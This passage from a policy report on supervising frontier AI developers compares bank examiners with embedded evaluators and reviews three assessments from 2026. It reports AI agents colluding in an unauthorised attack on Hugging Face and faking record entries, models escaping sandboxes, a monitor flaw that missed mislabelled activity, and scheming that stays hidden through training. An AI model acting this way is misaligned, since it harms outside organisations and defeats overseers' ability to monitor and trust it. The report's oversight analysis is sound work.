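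An inspector needs to see more in person at a plant than at a bank. An AI developer is closer to a bank, because many of the events that matter leave digital records that an examiner could read remotely. The exceptions mostly involve how people behave, such as a team that has stopped taking alerts seriously or a manager who discourages staff from reporting problems.

### How much presence regulators use

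Regulators differ widely in how much time their staff spend inside companies. The OCC keeps staff on site continuously at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets and at those with a foreign parent, according to its *Large and Global Financial Institution List*. The Federal Reserve dedicates a team to each of the largest banks (15 to 20 people as of 2014), but the team need not work in the bank's offices. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

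The European Central Bank assigns each large bank a standing team, which monitors it mainly from outside, and sends a different team to carry out on-site inspections lasting weeks or months. The inspectors therefore arrive with fewer preconceptions about the bank, but they have to learn how it works each time.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, that the NRC has two or more resident inspectors at each plant. They also cite the more extreme case of American slaughterhouses, which may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

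The OCC has had doubts about stationing examiners inside banks. In December 2013, a team of foreign supervisors whom the agency had asked to review its work recommended moving resident examiners out of the largest banks, according to American Banker's *Examiners-in-Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision* reports that the agency then planned to station fewer examiners at big banks and reassign its top experts to industry-wide reviews. More than a decade later, it still keeps examiners on site at the largest banks, so it evidently sees some value in the practice.

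Regulators also use rotation and cooling-off periods to keep examiners independent. The NRC has traditionally limited residents to seven years at one site. US law bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the agency, from taking paid work at a bank they examined.

### When to examine an AI developer

Charnock and colleagues compare several ways to time an outside assessment of an AI developer. They write about private evaluators who work by agreement, but most of their reasoning also applies to government examiners.

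| Timing | What it catches | What it can miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Changes as they happen; corrections that stop working | Problems that examiners have come to accept as normal | Permanent staff, and constant security and hosting by the company |
| Periodic | Trends between visits; weaknesses left uncorrected | Short-lived problems between visits; ordinary behaviour, if the company prepares | Regular but predictable effort on both sides |
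| Event-triggered | New risks after an incident, a jump in capability or a change in safeguards | Events that the company overlooks or does not report | Little in quiet periods, but sudden demand for staff |
| Unannounced | Ordinary conditions, before anyone can tidy up | Slow changes that a short visit cannot show | Access and staff time at short notice, and perhaps an interrupted training run |

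Event-triggered examination can use scarce experts efficiently by sending them where something has changed, but it relies on the company to recognise the event. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, engineers took about two months to understand what the unauthorised traffic meant, so a duty to call in examiners might not have triggered an examination during that time.

Surprise visits are harder to arrange at an AI company than at a food factory. Visitors may need vetting, company-managed devices and an escort before they can see anything useful. Charnock and colleagues also expect developers to be reluctant to agree to such visits. A statute could remove the need for developers' agreement, but visitors would still need the same preparation. Unannounced checks therefore make the most sense for examiners who already have clearance and working accounts.

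Examiners also need some freedom to extend a visit. METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI investigating that incident but needed six. A fixed end date makes costs predictable but can stop examiners just as they find something unexpected. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on what would complete a review and setting a maximum length.

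The paper concludes that continuous assessment is "likely already warranted". Developers often deploy new models internally, give models more tools and change how they monitor them, so a clean result can soon be out of date. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, the paper recommends regular reviews, with extra ones after important events, but only temporarily.

### Do examiners need to live in the building?

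Bennett considers permanently resident examiners optional and argues that AI resembles finance, where examiners can do nearly everything remotely. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could in theory work remotely if they had the same access as a remote employee. They still prefer on-site work because evaluators would understand the organisation better, get answers from staff faster and use sensitive systems under tighter physical security.

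The security argument is sound, but it justifies only a secure room at the company for examiners to use when needed. Understanding the organisation is a better reason for permanent desks, because staff know things that nobody has written down, and someone who attends the meetings can see whether decisions follow the official process. The paper also notes the drawback that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. More desks would not necessarily prevent this.

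The first two embedded assessments of AI developers, in 2026, lasted three weeks and six days respectively, too brief to settle whether supervisors need resident examiners. British practice shows that a serious supervisor can oversee banks without them. For AI, a sensible law would guarantee continuous access to systems, records and staff, along with office space on request, and let the supervisor decide how many examiners to station on site. The supervisor could then change that number as it learned what examiners on site notice that remote colleagues miss.

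### A design that combines residents and specialists

The most detailed proposal for staffing an AI supervisor is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). A standing government oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's, would examine each developer's safety practices, and separate government evaluation teams would test the models. The two kinds of evidence would check each other. A model test can reveal that a developer did nothing after its system crossed a danger threshold, while an examination can uncover a promised test that was never run.

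Most examinations would be scheduled reviews. An incident report or a whistleblower could also prompt a *for-cause* examination, which looks into a specific suspicion. Examiners would rotate and face limits on taking jobs at the companies they examine. ARI would allow accredited private firms to take over some examinations later, but the government would always conduct a share itself to keep the skill needed to check the firms' work.

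ARI has also published a fictional account of how its plan might work over a year at a developer called Unicorn AI. In it, a resident team of 10 to 12 people under an examiner-in-charge reads internal test results and records of who raised concerns with whom. Because the team is there every day, it notices when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes only two, and asks why.

In the story, Unicorn tells the team 45 days before it plans to use a new model internally. Specialists then arrive from a national laboratory, where each group covers one kind of risk across all developers. They have 30 days to test a version of the model without its safety measures, using tests Unicorn has never seen. They find that the model is better at cyberattacks than Unicorn's own tests had suggested, and good enough to cross a threshold in Unicorn's safety framework. The examiner-in-charge sends a findings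 letter. Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan, and internal use stops until Unicorn completes the corrections.

The division of labour is persuasive because residents would know when a developer was behaving unusually for that developer, and the specialists could tell whether its results were unusual for the industry. It also reduces the risk of examiners growing too close to one company, since the specialists don't depend on its goodwill. But the story makes the supervisor's work look easy. Unicorn at first believes its safeguards are enough but soon submits a plan to correct them, and the specialists happen to have better tools than the developer. The story doesn't cover what would happen if Unicorn's staff were so far ahead that the government's tests found nothing.

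### How many people would it take?

ARI's figures allow a rough estimate for five developers. The middle case assumes 11 resident examiners at each developer, or 55 in total. It also assumes that each developer produces three new models a year, and that specialists test each model for 30 days before internal use and for another 30 days before release. That makes 30 tests a year across the five developers.

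ARI's plan covers five areas of risk. If each test needs three specialists per area for a month, it occupies 15 people, and 30 tests take 450 months of work. If each specialist spends nine months a year on testing and the rest on leave, training and building new tests, the supervisor would need 50 specialists. The last assumption is one manager, lawyer or other support worker for every four examiners and specialists.

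| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident examiners per developer | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| New models per developer per year | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Resident examiners in total | 50 | 55 | 100 |
| Specialists | 33 | 50 | 67 |
| Managers, lawyers and support | 21 | 26 | 42 |
| **Total staff** | **104** | **131** | **209** |

The high case uses the top of the Federal Reserve's 2014 range for the size of the resident teams. The team sizes, the number of risk areas and the length of a test come from existing practice or from ARI, and the other inputs are guesses. The estimate depends heavily on the number of models, because one more model per developer per year would require about 17 more specialists.

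Hsu's figures suggest that 11 residents would be barely enough. If each works 44 weeks a year, the team has 484 weeks of labour. Two examinations of the largest size, each taking 12 people 12 weeks, would use 288 of them and leave the equivalent of four or five people for daily monitoring. A third examination would leave about one. The team would also have to borrow one person for each of these examinations, since it has only 11.

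If the supervisor replaced resident examiners with two large examinations a year at each of the five developers, it would still need about 33 full-time examiners, compared with 55 residents, and nobody would be watching the companies between visits.

Even the high estimate is small by the standards of bank supervision. Compliance Week counted about 620 examiners in the OCC's large-bank programme alone in the mid-2010s. Recruitment would be the harder problem, because developers pay very high salaries for the skills the specialists would need. ARI proposes giving the supervisor dedicated funding and special hiring and pay powers, possibly by housing the work in a national laboratory.

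## What happened when outside evaluators worked inside AI companies?

Private evaluators completed three assessments inside AI companies in 2026, two at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, took part in all three. Inside access let the evaluators find weaknesses that a company had missed and compare its public statements with what it wrote privately. But the companies controlled the evaluators' data and could remove information from their reports. Both companies agreed to further assessments in the autumn.

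| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One METR staff member | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days over three visits | Eleven weeks |
| Subject | Systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's AI agents | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
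| Access | Some of those systems | Data that OpenAI supplied; talks with nine researchers | Internal data; about 15 interviews; a private risk report |
| Payment | METR's policy is to take none | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None, but free model use |
| Publication | A short public account | A public report, after redactions | A public report without most of the key evidence |
| Main finding | Several vulnerabilities unknown to Anthropic | About 700 agents joined an attack on another company | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

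### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks *red-teaming* (attacking with permission to find weaknesses) part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. METR reports that the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and METR judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in the sabotage risk report for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

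A single outsider quickly found problems that Anthropic's own staff had missed, which is an encouraging sign for placing examiners inside AI companies. But Anthropic is only one company, and it volunteered, so this result is little guide to what examiners would find at a reluctant one.

The public also has to rely on METR's account of how serious the problems were. METR gave Anthropic the full 26-page report but showed some of its own staff only a redacted version. The secrecy makes sense because the details would help an attacker, but it means nobody outside the company has a duty to check that Anthropic fixes the remaining weaknesses. A supervisor could keep the full list of weaknesses and verify each repair, as bank examiners do with matters requiring attention (MRAs).

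### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides also agreed to leave out three questions that a supervisor would want answered: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach went, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

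Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site. They began with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps in this evidence in their first two drafts, and OpenAI invited them back each time. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a broader set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This led them to expand and revise their report substantially. For example, they discovered that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was one agent's name.

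The evaluators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks. About 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries that agents had made as experiments. The evaluators found no large-scale falsification but could not rule it out, so examiners of AI developers may have to check whether the systems they examine have tampered with the records.

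Their evidence had other limits. The evaluators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They could request data but could not retrieve it themselves from OpenAI's infrastructure. To check for gaps in the transcripts, they randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts captured slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

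The three evaluators could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 of free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI limited how fast the evaluators could work, but had raised the limit tenfold by the last visit. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages, which the evaluators could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

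GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any. A supervisor could reduce this risk by paying for its own computing power and repeating important parts of the analysis with another developer's model. That model would have to run on OpenAI's premises because the transcripts contain trade secrets.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's public report, but METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its work. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report points out. The evaluators could quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, while their private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred.

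METR also acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators after an incident. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. Bank examiners can also grow too sympathetic to the companies they supervise, but they do not need a company's invitation to examine it again.

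### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

In its longest assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the development of new ones. This matters to supervisors because faster development leaves less time to check each model. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR used about 28 weeks of labour in total, compared with 72 to 144 for the largest bank examinations.

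METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to *well-specified tasks*, which have clear instructions and a clear test of success. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

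The main measurement behind the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Method | New rate as a multiple of the old rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
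| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |

For example, if the index had been rising by 10 points a year, the main estimate would mean it now rises by 19, with a plausible range of 15 to 28. METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

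METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. News coverage left out some of this detail. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's, which was about well-specified tasks.

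### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that it could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

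METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what it meant as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is less cautious and reads METR as implying that a stronger argument lies behind the public one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

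Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors do the same, which would make the problem worse. But outsiders cannot tell whether every redaction was necessary. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A supervisor could also read all the evidence and act on it without making it public.

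The assessment also showed that a company can be less certain in private than in public. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it omitted how close to two Anthropic thought the factor might be.

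METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July. But METR finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded after reading the longer assessment that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR can publish this disagreement, but Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides whether it has been crossed. A supervisor with legal powers could make that decision itself, or at least require Anthropic to justify its answer.

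### The arrangements from October and November

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo, a private evaluator, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the way the incident unfolded supports the argument.

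On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

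OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the assessors may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The programme also has procedures for disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

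Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the means of controlling them or their successors. If all six work full time, the project will take about 100 person-weeks, comparable to a large bank examination.

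Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Even if OpenAI removes a finding, readers can still learn how much Apollo could see.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and their subjects of study but agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. The pilot may still lead to broader access, but outsiders cannot enforce Altman's promise, because no contract or statute backs it.

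Charnock and colleagues propose a stricter standard. Evaluators would have the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who do similar risk assessments. The company would have to give them any further information they requested or tell them its specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and control its wording, apart from narrow redactions of sensitive information. If a company kept to these terms, it could not quietly narrow an investigation.

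### Is an embedded evaluator like a bank examiner?

Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors in the September essay that committed Anthropic to hosting them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority over it.

Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a company could not audit it.

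METR responds mainly by disclosing its ties, its use of free credits and whether anything important was redacted. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR's willingness to criticise its host also counts in its favour. In May, METR (2026) wrote publicly that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November it disagreed with Anthropic again over the early-warning threshold. However, METR's account of the OpenAI investigation shows that its relationship with its host still affects how it writes.

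A law could easily fix the funding problem. The OCC also gets most of its funding from the industry it supervises, but its fees are compulsory, so banks cannot withhold them from an examiner they dislike. A similar fee on AI developers could pay for evaluators and their computing power.

The objection about size is weaker. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. But the Federal Reserve's small dedicated teams supervised banks with far more employees than Anthropic has. Examiners do not need to match a company's staff if they can choose what to inspect and require the company to do much of the work. Six evaluators would still struggle to cover every important risk at a developer. ARI's plan would assign about twice that many residents to each developer.

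Gyges ranks the lack of authority last among these objections, but it is the main difference between an evaluator and a supervisor.

| | Bank examiner | Embedded evaluator in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Statute | The company's consent |
| Choice of subject | The supervisor decides | The evaluator and company agree |
| Response to a serious weakness | A formal finding, then an order or penalty if the legal test is met | A private warning or public criticism |
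| Power to stop an activity | Through the agency's legal orders | None |
| Reporting to the public | Mostly confidential | Often public, after redactions |
| If the company withdraws cooperation | The agency can enforce its access | The assessment may end |

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time. Embedded evaluators can detect problems and challenge decisions, but the company decides what happens next. Evaluators have some influence because they can publish their findings, which bank examiners mostly cannot do. But a public report takes time to write and clear, and OpenAI can ask for a further delay, so publication would be a poor way to stop a training run that seemed immediately dangerous.

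The companies and METR defend the arrangements mainly by pointing to what outsiders can learn. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. METR called its OpenAI investigation an excellent precedent for independent inquiries into AI incidents. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the objection that evaluators cannot make a company act on their findings.

Better agreements could help. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators take unresolved concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government agency if other safeguards failed. The company would also publish its response to each report. This would make warnings harder to ignore, but only the agency could impose a penalty, and only if it already had that power. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest going further by using contracts to give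 an outsider the power to stop an activity, even before the law requires such an arrangement. A contract would be much stronger than a promise, but a company could still refuse to sign or renew it.

A statute could give these private evaluators' work legal force. The supervisor would choose the evaluators, set their questions, pay them from compulsory fees and receive their unredacted reports. That would let a government use skills it would otherwise struggle to hire. The government would still need enough experts of its own to judge the reports. It would also need more than one evaluator to choose from, because METR took part in every assessment completed in 2026 and also works for both companies under the new arrangements.

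## What should an examiner look at inside an AI developer?

An examiner should test a developer's systems, talk to its staff and read its documents, because each source can expose errors in the other two. Charnock and colleagues recommend this combination in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. No AI law in force is known to give government examiners all three kinds of access.

### Systems, people and documents

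Direct testing of *systems* shows whether a safeguard works in practice. It is especially useful where two systems interact, since each may work well alone. In METR's pilot at Anthropic, the monitors checked only activity that other software had labelled as coming from one tool, so they missed mislabelled activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. But a test can mislead if it runs on a copy that differs from the live version. A safeguard can also pass every test and still fail because staff ignore its alerts.

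Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which procedures their colleagues skip and where they expect the next failure. Staff can also mislead an examiner if they are wrong, know only their own part of the company or hold back what they know.

*Documents* show what happened before the examiner arrived and what the company knew when it made a decision. Even accurate documents can mislead. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The figure could be correct for the activity it described and still not reflect that gap. An examiner would have to ask the staff what the figure left out, then test their answer on the live system.

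### Three areas to examine first

The paper recommends starting with three areas, all concerning developers' use of their own models. AI agents inside a company may have fewer restrictions than the public versions and may be able to reach model weights or start training runs.

**Monitoring of internal agents.** Examiners would check whether monitors cover the riskiest activity and detect harmful behaviour, and whether someone reviews the alerts in time. METR found that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning and 52% when they could not. Human review of alerts has had less scrutiny. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated this stage of its monitoring, and METR does not mention testing it in the account of its pilot. Many monitors work after the event, so even a correct alert may come too late.

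**Permissions and security controls** limit the damage an agent can do if monitoring fails. One common control is a *sandbox*, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Anthropic disclosed that some of its test machines mistakenly had live internet access, and that models it meant to isolate broke into three organisations' systems. It also reports sandboxing only some of its internal agents. An examiner would ask how Anthropic decides which agents to sandbox, and whether the others can reach anything that calls for tighter control. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of this area when they wrote in September.

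**Model alignment.** A model is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. Examiners would look at what the training process rewards, how models behave in use, and whether today's alignment methods will work on stronger models. For example, a configuration error at Anthropic made rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. That could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing.

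A test of the finished model cannot assess the first two areas, because monitoring and permissions belong to the company, not the model. It can also miss alignment problems. Charnock and colleagues cite research by Apollo Research showing that *scheming*, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, can increase during training and then become hidden as the model learns to describe its reasoning in innocent terms. Even a test designed to find misalignment can miss it. Anthropic's automated tests detected no severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, although the model readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A model that a company uses only internally may never undergo a pre-release test.

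### How deep into the model?

Examiners can study a model at several depths. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the options. The table arranges them by the question each helps to answer. A *checkpoint* is a version of the model saved during training.

| Access | Question it helps to answer | What it can miss |
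|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | What does the model do when asked? | Whether a failure was inability or refusal |
| Reasoning traces | Did the model fail, refuse or hold back? | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| A version without safety training | What could the model do if it stopped refusing? | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When did a behaviour appear, and did later training remove it? | Why it changed, unless examiners also see the training tasks |
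| Internal states and weights | Does the model register something it does not express? Can more training bring out a hidden ability? | Whatever today's methods for interpreting internal states cannot detect |

The deepest access gives the most reliable results but carries the greatest risk of theft, because it could help someone reconstruct the model. Examiners can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

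Examiners need enough time to make use of deep access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that time, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses but can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones.

### What examiners can do without

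To find out whether training rewarded deception, examiners need to see the training tasks, the scoring rules and some checkpoints. They can usually do without the full training algorithm and the settings that make it efficient, the parts competitors would most like to have. If there is a fault in how the algorithm was set up, as with Anthropic's reward error, examiners need to see only the relevant part of it.

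Examiners also do not need every training task. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers share a random sample, since this material is mainly sensitive in bulk. If 5% of the tasks rewarded cheating, a random sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of including none of them. A clean sample of 60 is therefore fairly strong evidence that fewer than one task in 20 rewards cheating. To rule out a rate of one in 100 with the same confidence, examiners would need about 300 tasks. Examiners, not the developer, should draw the sample, and they should also search for the kinds of task that worry them most, because a random sample is likely to miss a single disastrous task among thousands.

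Apollo Research proposes that a third party review sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which would suit a supervisor as well.

### How sure can an examiner be?

Access determines how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this:

- **AAL-1** matches the best practice of January 2026, when the paper appeared. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge particular systems. The paper recommends this level as the baseline for frontier AI.
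- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** take still less for granted. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet.

The embedded assessments of 2026 went deeper than most earlier tests, but each covered too little of the company to clearly qualify as AAL-2. A supervisor would initially face the same technical limits. A law against false statements would discourage companies from lying to examiners, but it would not help examiners detect lies. Examiners' reports should therefore state which claims they verified themselves and which they accepted from the company.

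### A worked example

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. The invented case below shows how examiners might do this.

A developer called Alder wants to use a new model internally. Under its safety framework, a model counts as dangerous if it breaks into a simulated company network without help in at least 20% of attempts. Alder states in its risk report that the new model lacks this capability.

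**The examiners read the internal evaluation.** Alder ran 50 attempts, five on each of ten simulated networks, and the model succeeded in two (4%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so chance is unlikely to explain a score so far below 20%. But a low score supports the claim only if the test was good. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives two criteria: the test should measure what it claims to measure, and its conditions should reflect real use. The simulated networks are realistic, but the test conditions don't reflect real use, because Alder gave the model basic tools and stopped each attempt after two hours, while its own engineers give their agents better tools and let them work overnight.

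**Examiners check how hard the testers tried.** *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should have to justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that testers did enough to bring out a model's abilities. Alder cannot justify that assumption, because the model tried and failed in only 13 of the 48 failed attempts in the logs. Another 15 were refusals, and 20 ran out of time while the model was still making progress.

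**The examiners rerun a sample.** They first repeat 20 attempts under Alder's conditions to see whether they get a similar result. Then they make 40 attempts with the engineers' usual tools, a 12-hour limit and a version of the model without safety training. Half of these attempts use the supervisor's own networks, which Alder has never seen. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that evaluators need to keep such tests private to preserve their value.

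| Who ran the test | Conditions | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Basic tools, safety-trained model, two hours | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| Examiners | The same | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Examiners | Better tools, no safety training, 12 hours | 40 | 13 (33%) |

Alder evidently reported its result honestly, but the new result shows that Alder had no good basis for saying the model lacked the capability. The new result's 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 49%, so it does not quite prove that the model has crossed the threshold.

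The examiners interview all six members of the test team separately and ask each the same questions. One tester had asked for longer attempts and been turned down. The manager explains that the two-hour limit kept the results comparable with those of earlier models. Internal messages support both accounts. Comparability is a sensible reason for the limit, but it does not justify the claim in the risk report. The tester also mentions that an earlier version had scored higher.

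**Examiners compare earlier checkpoints.** Alder's records show that a checkpoint from before the last stage of training succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts, or 18%. The last stage trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Chance may explain part of the fall to two successes, but the logs contain 15 refusals, so the model probably kept much of its ability and refused more often. Alder's framework did not require it to report results for earlier versions.

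Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* made such a comparison between an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and the released one. The released version schemed half as often when the testers gave it no particular goal, but the rate did not change significantly when they pushed it strongly towards one. Whether a later version looks safer can therefore depend on the test.

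**They write a finding.** It might read:

> Alder's evidence does not support its statement that the model lacks the capability. Alder ended the test too early, used weaker tools than its own staff use and counted refusals as failures. In the examiners' stronger test, the model succeeded in 13 of 40 attempts. Within 30 days, Alder must repeat the evaluation under realistic conditions and correct its risk report. Until then, it must treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This finding covers the current model and tools, and Alder must notify the examiners before changing either.

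The last sentence follows Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that findings state the conditions under which they remain valid. The finding does not mention the dissenting tester, because the logs and reruns support it without that testimony. It also leaves open whether the model would attack anyone in practice and whether Alder's safeguards could stop it, because those claims need separate evidence.

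### Models that recognise a test

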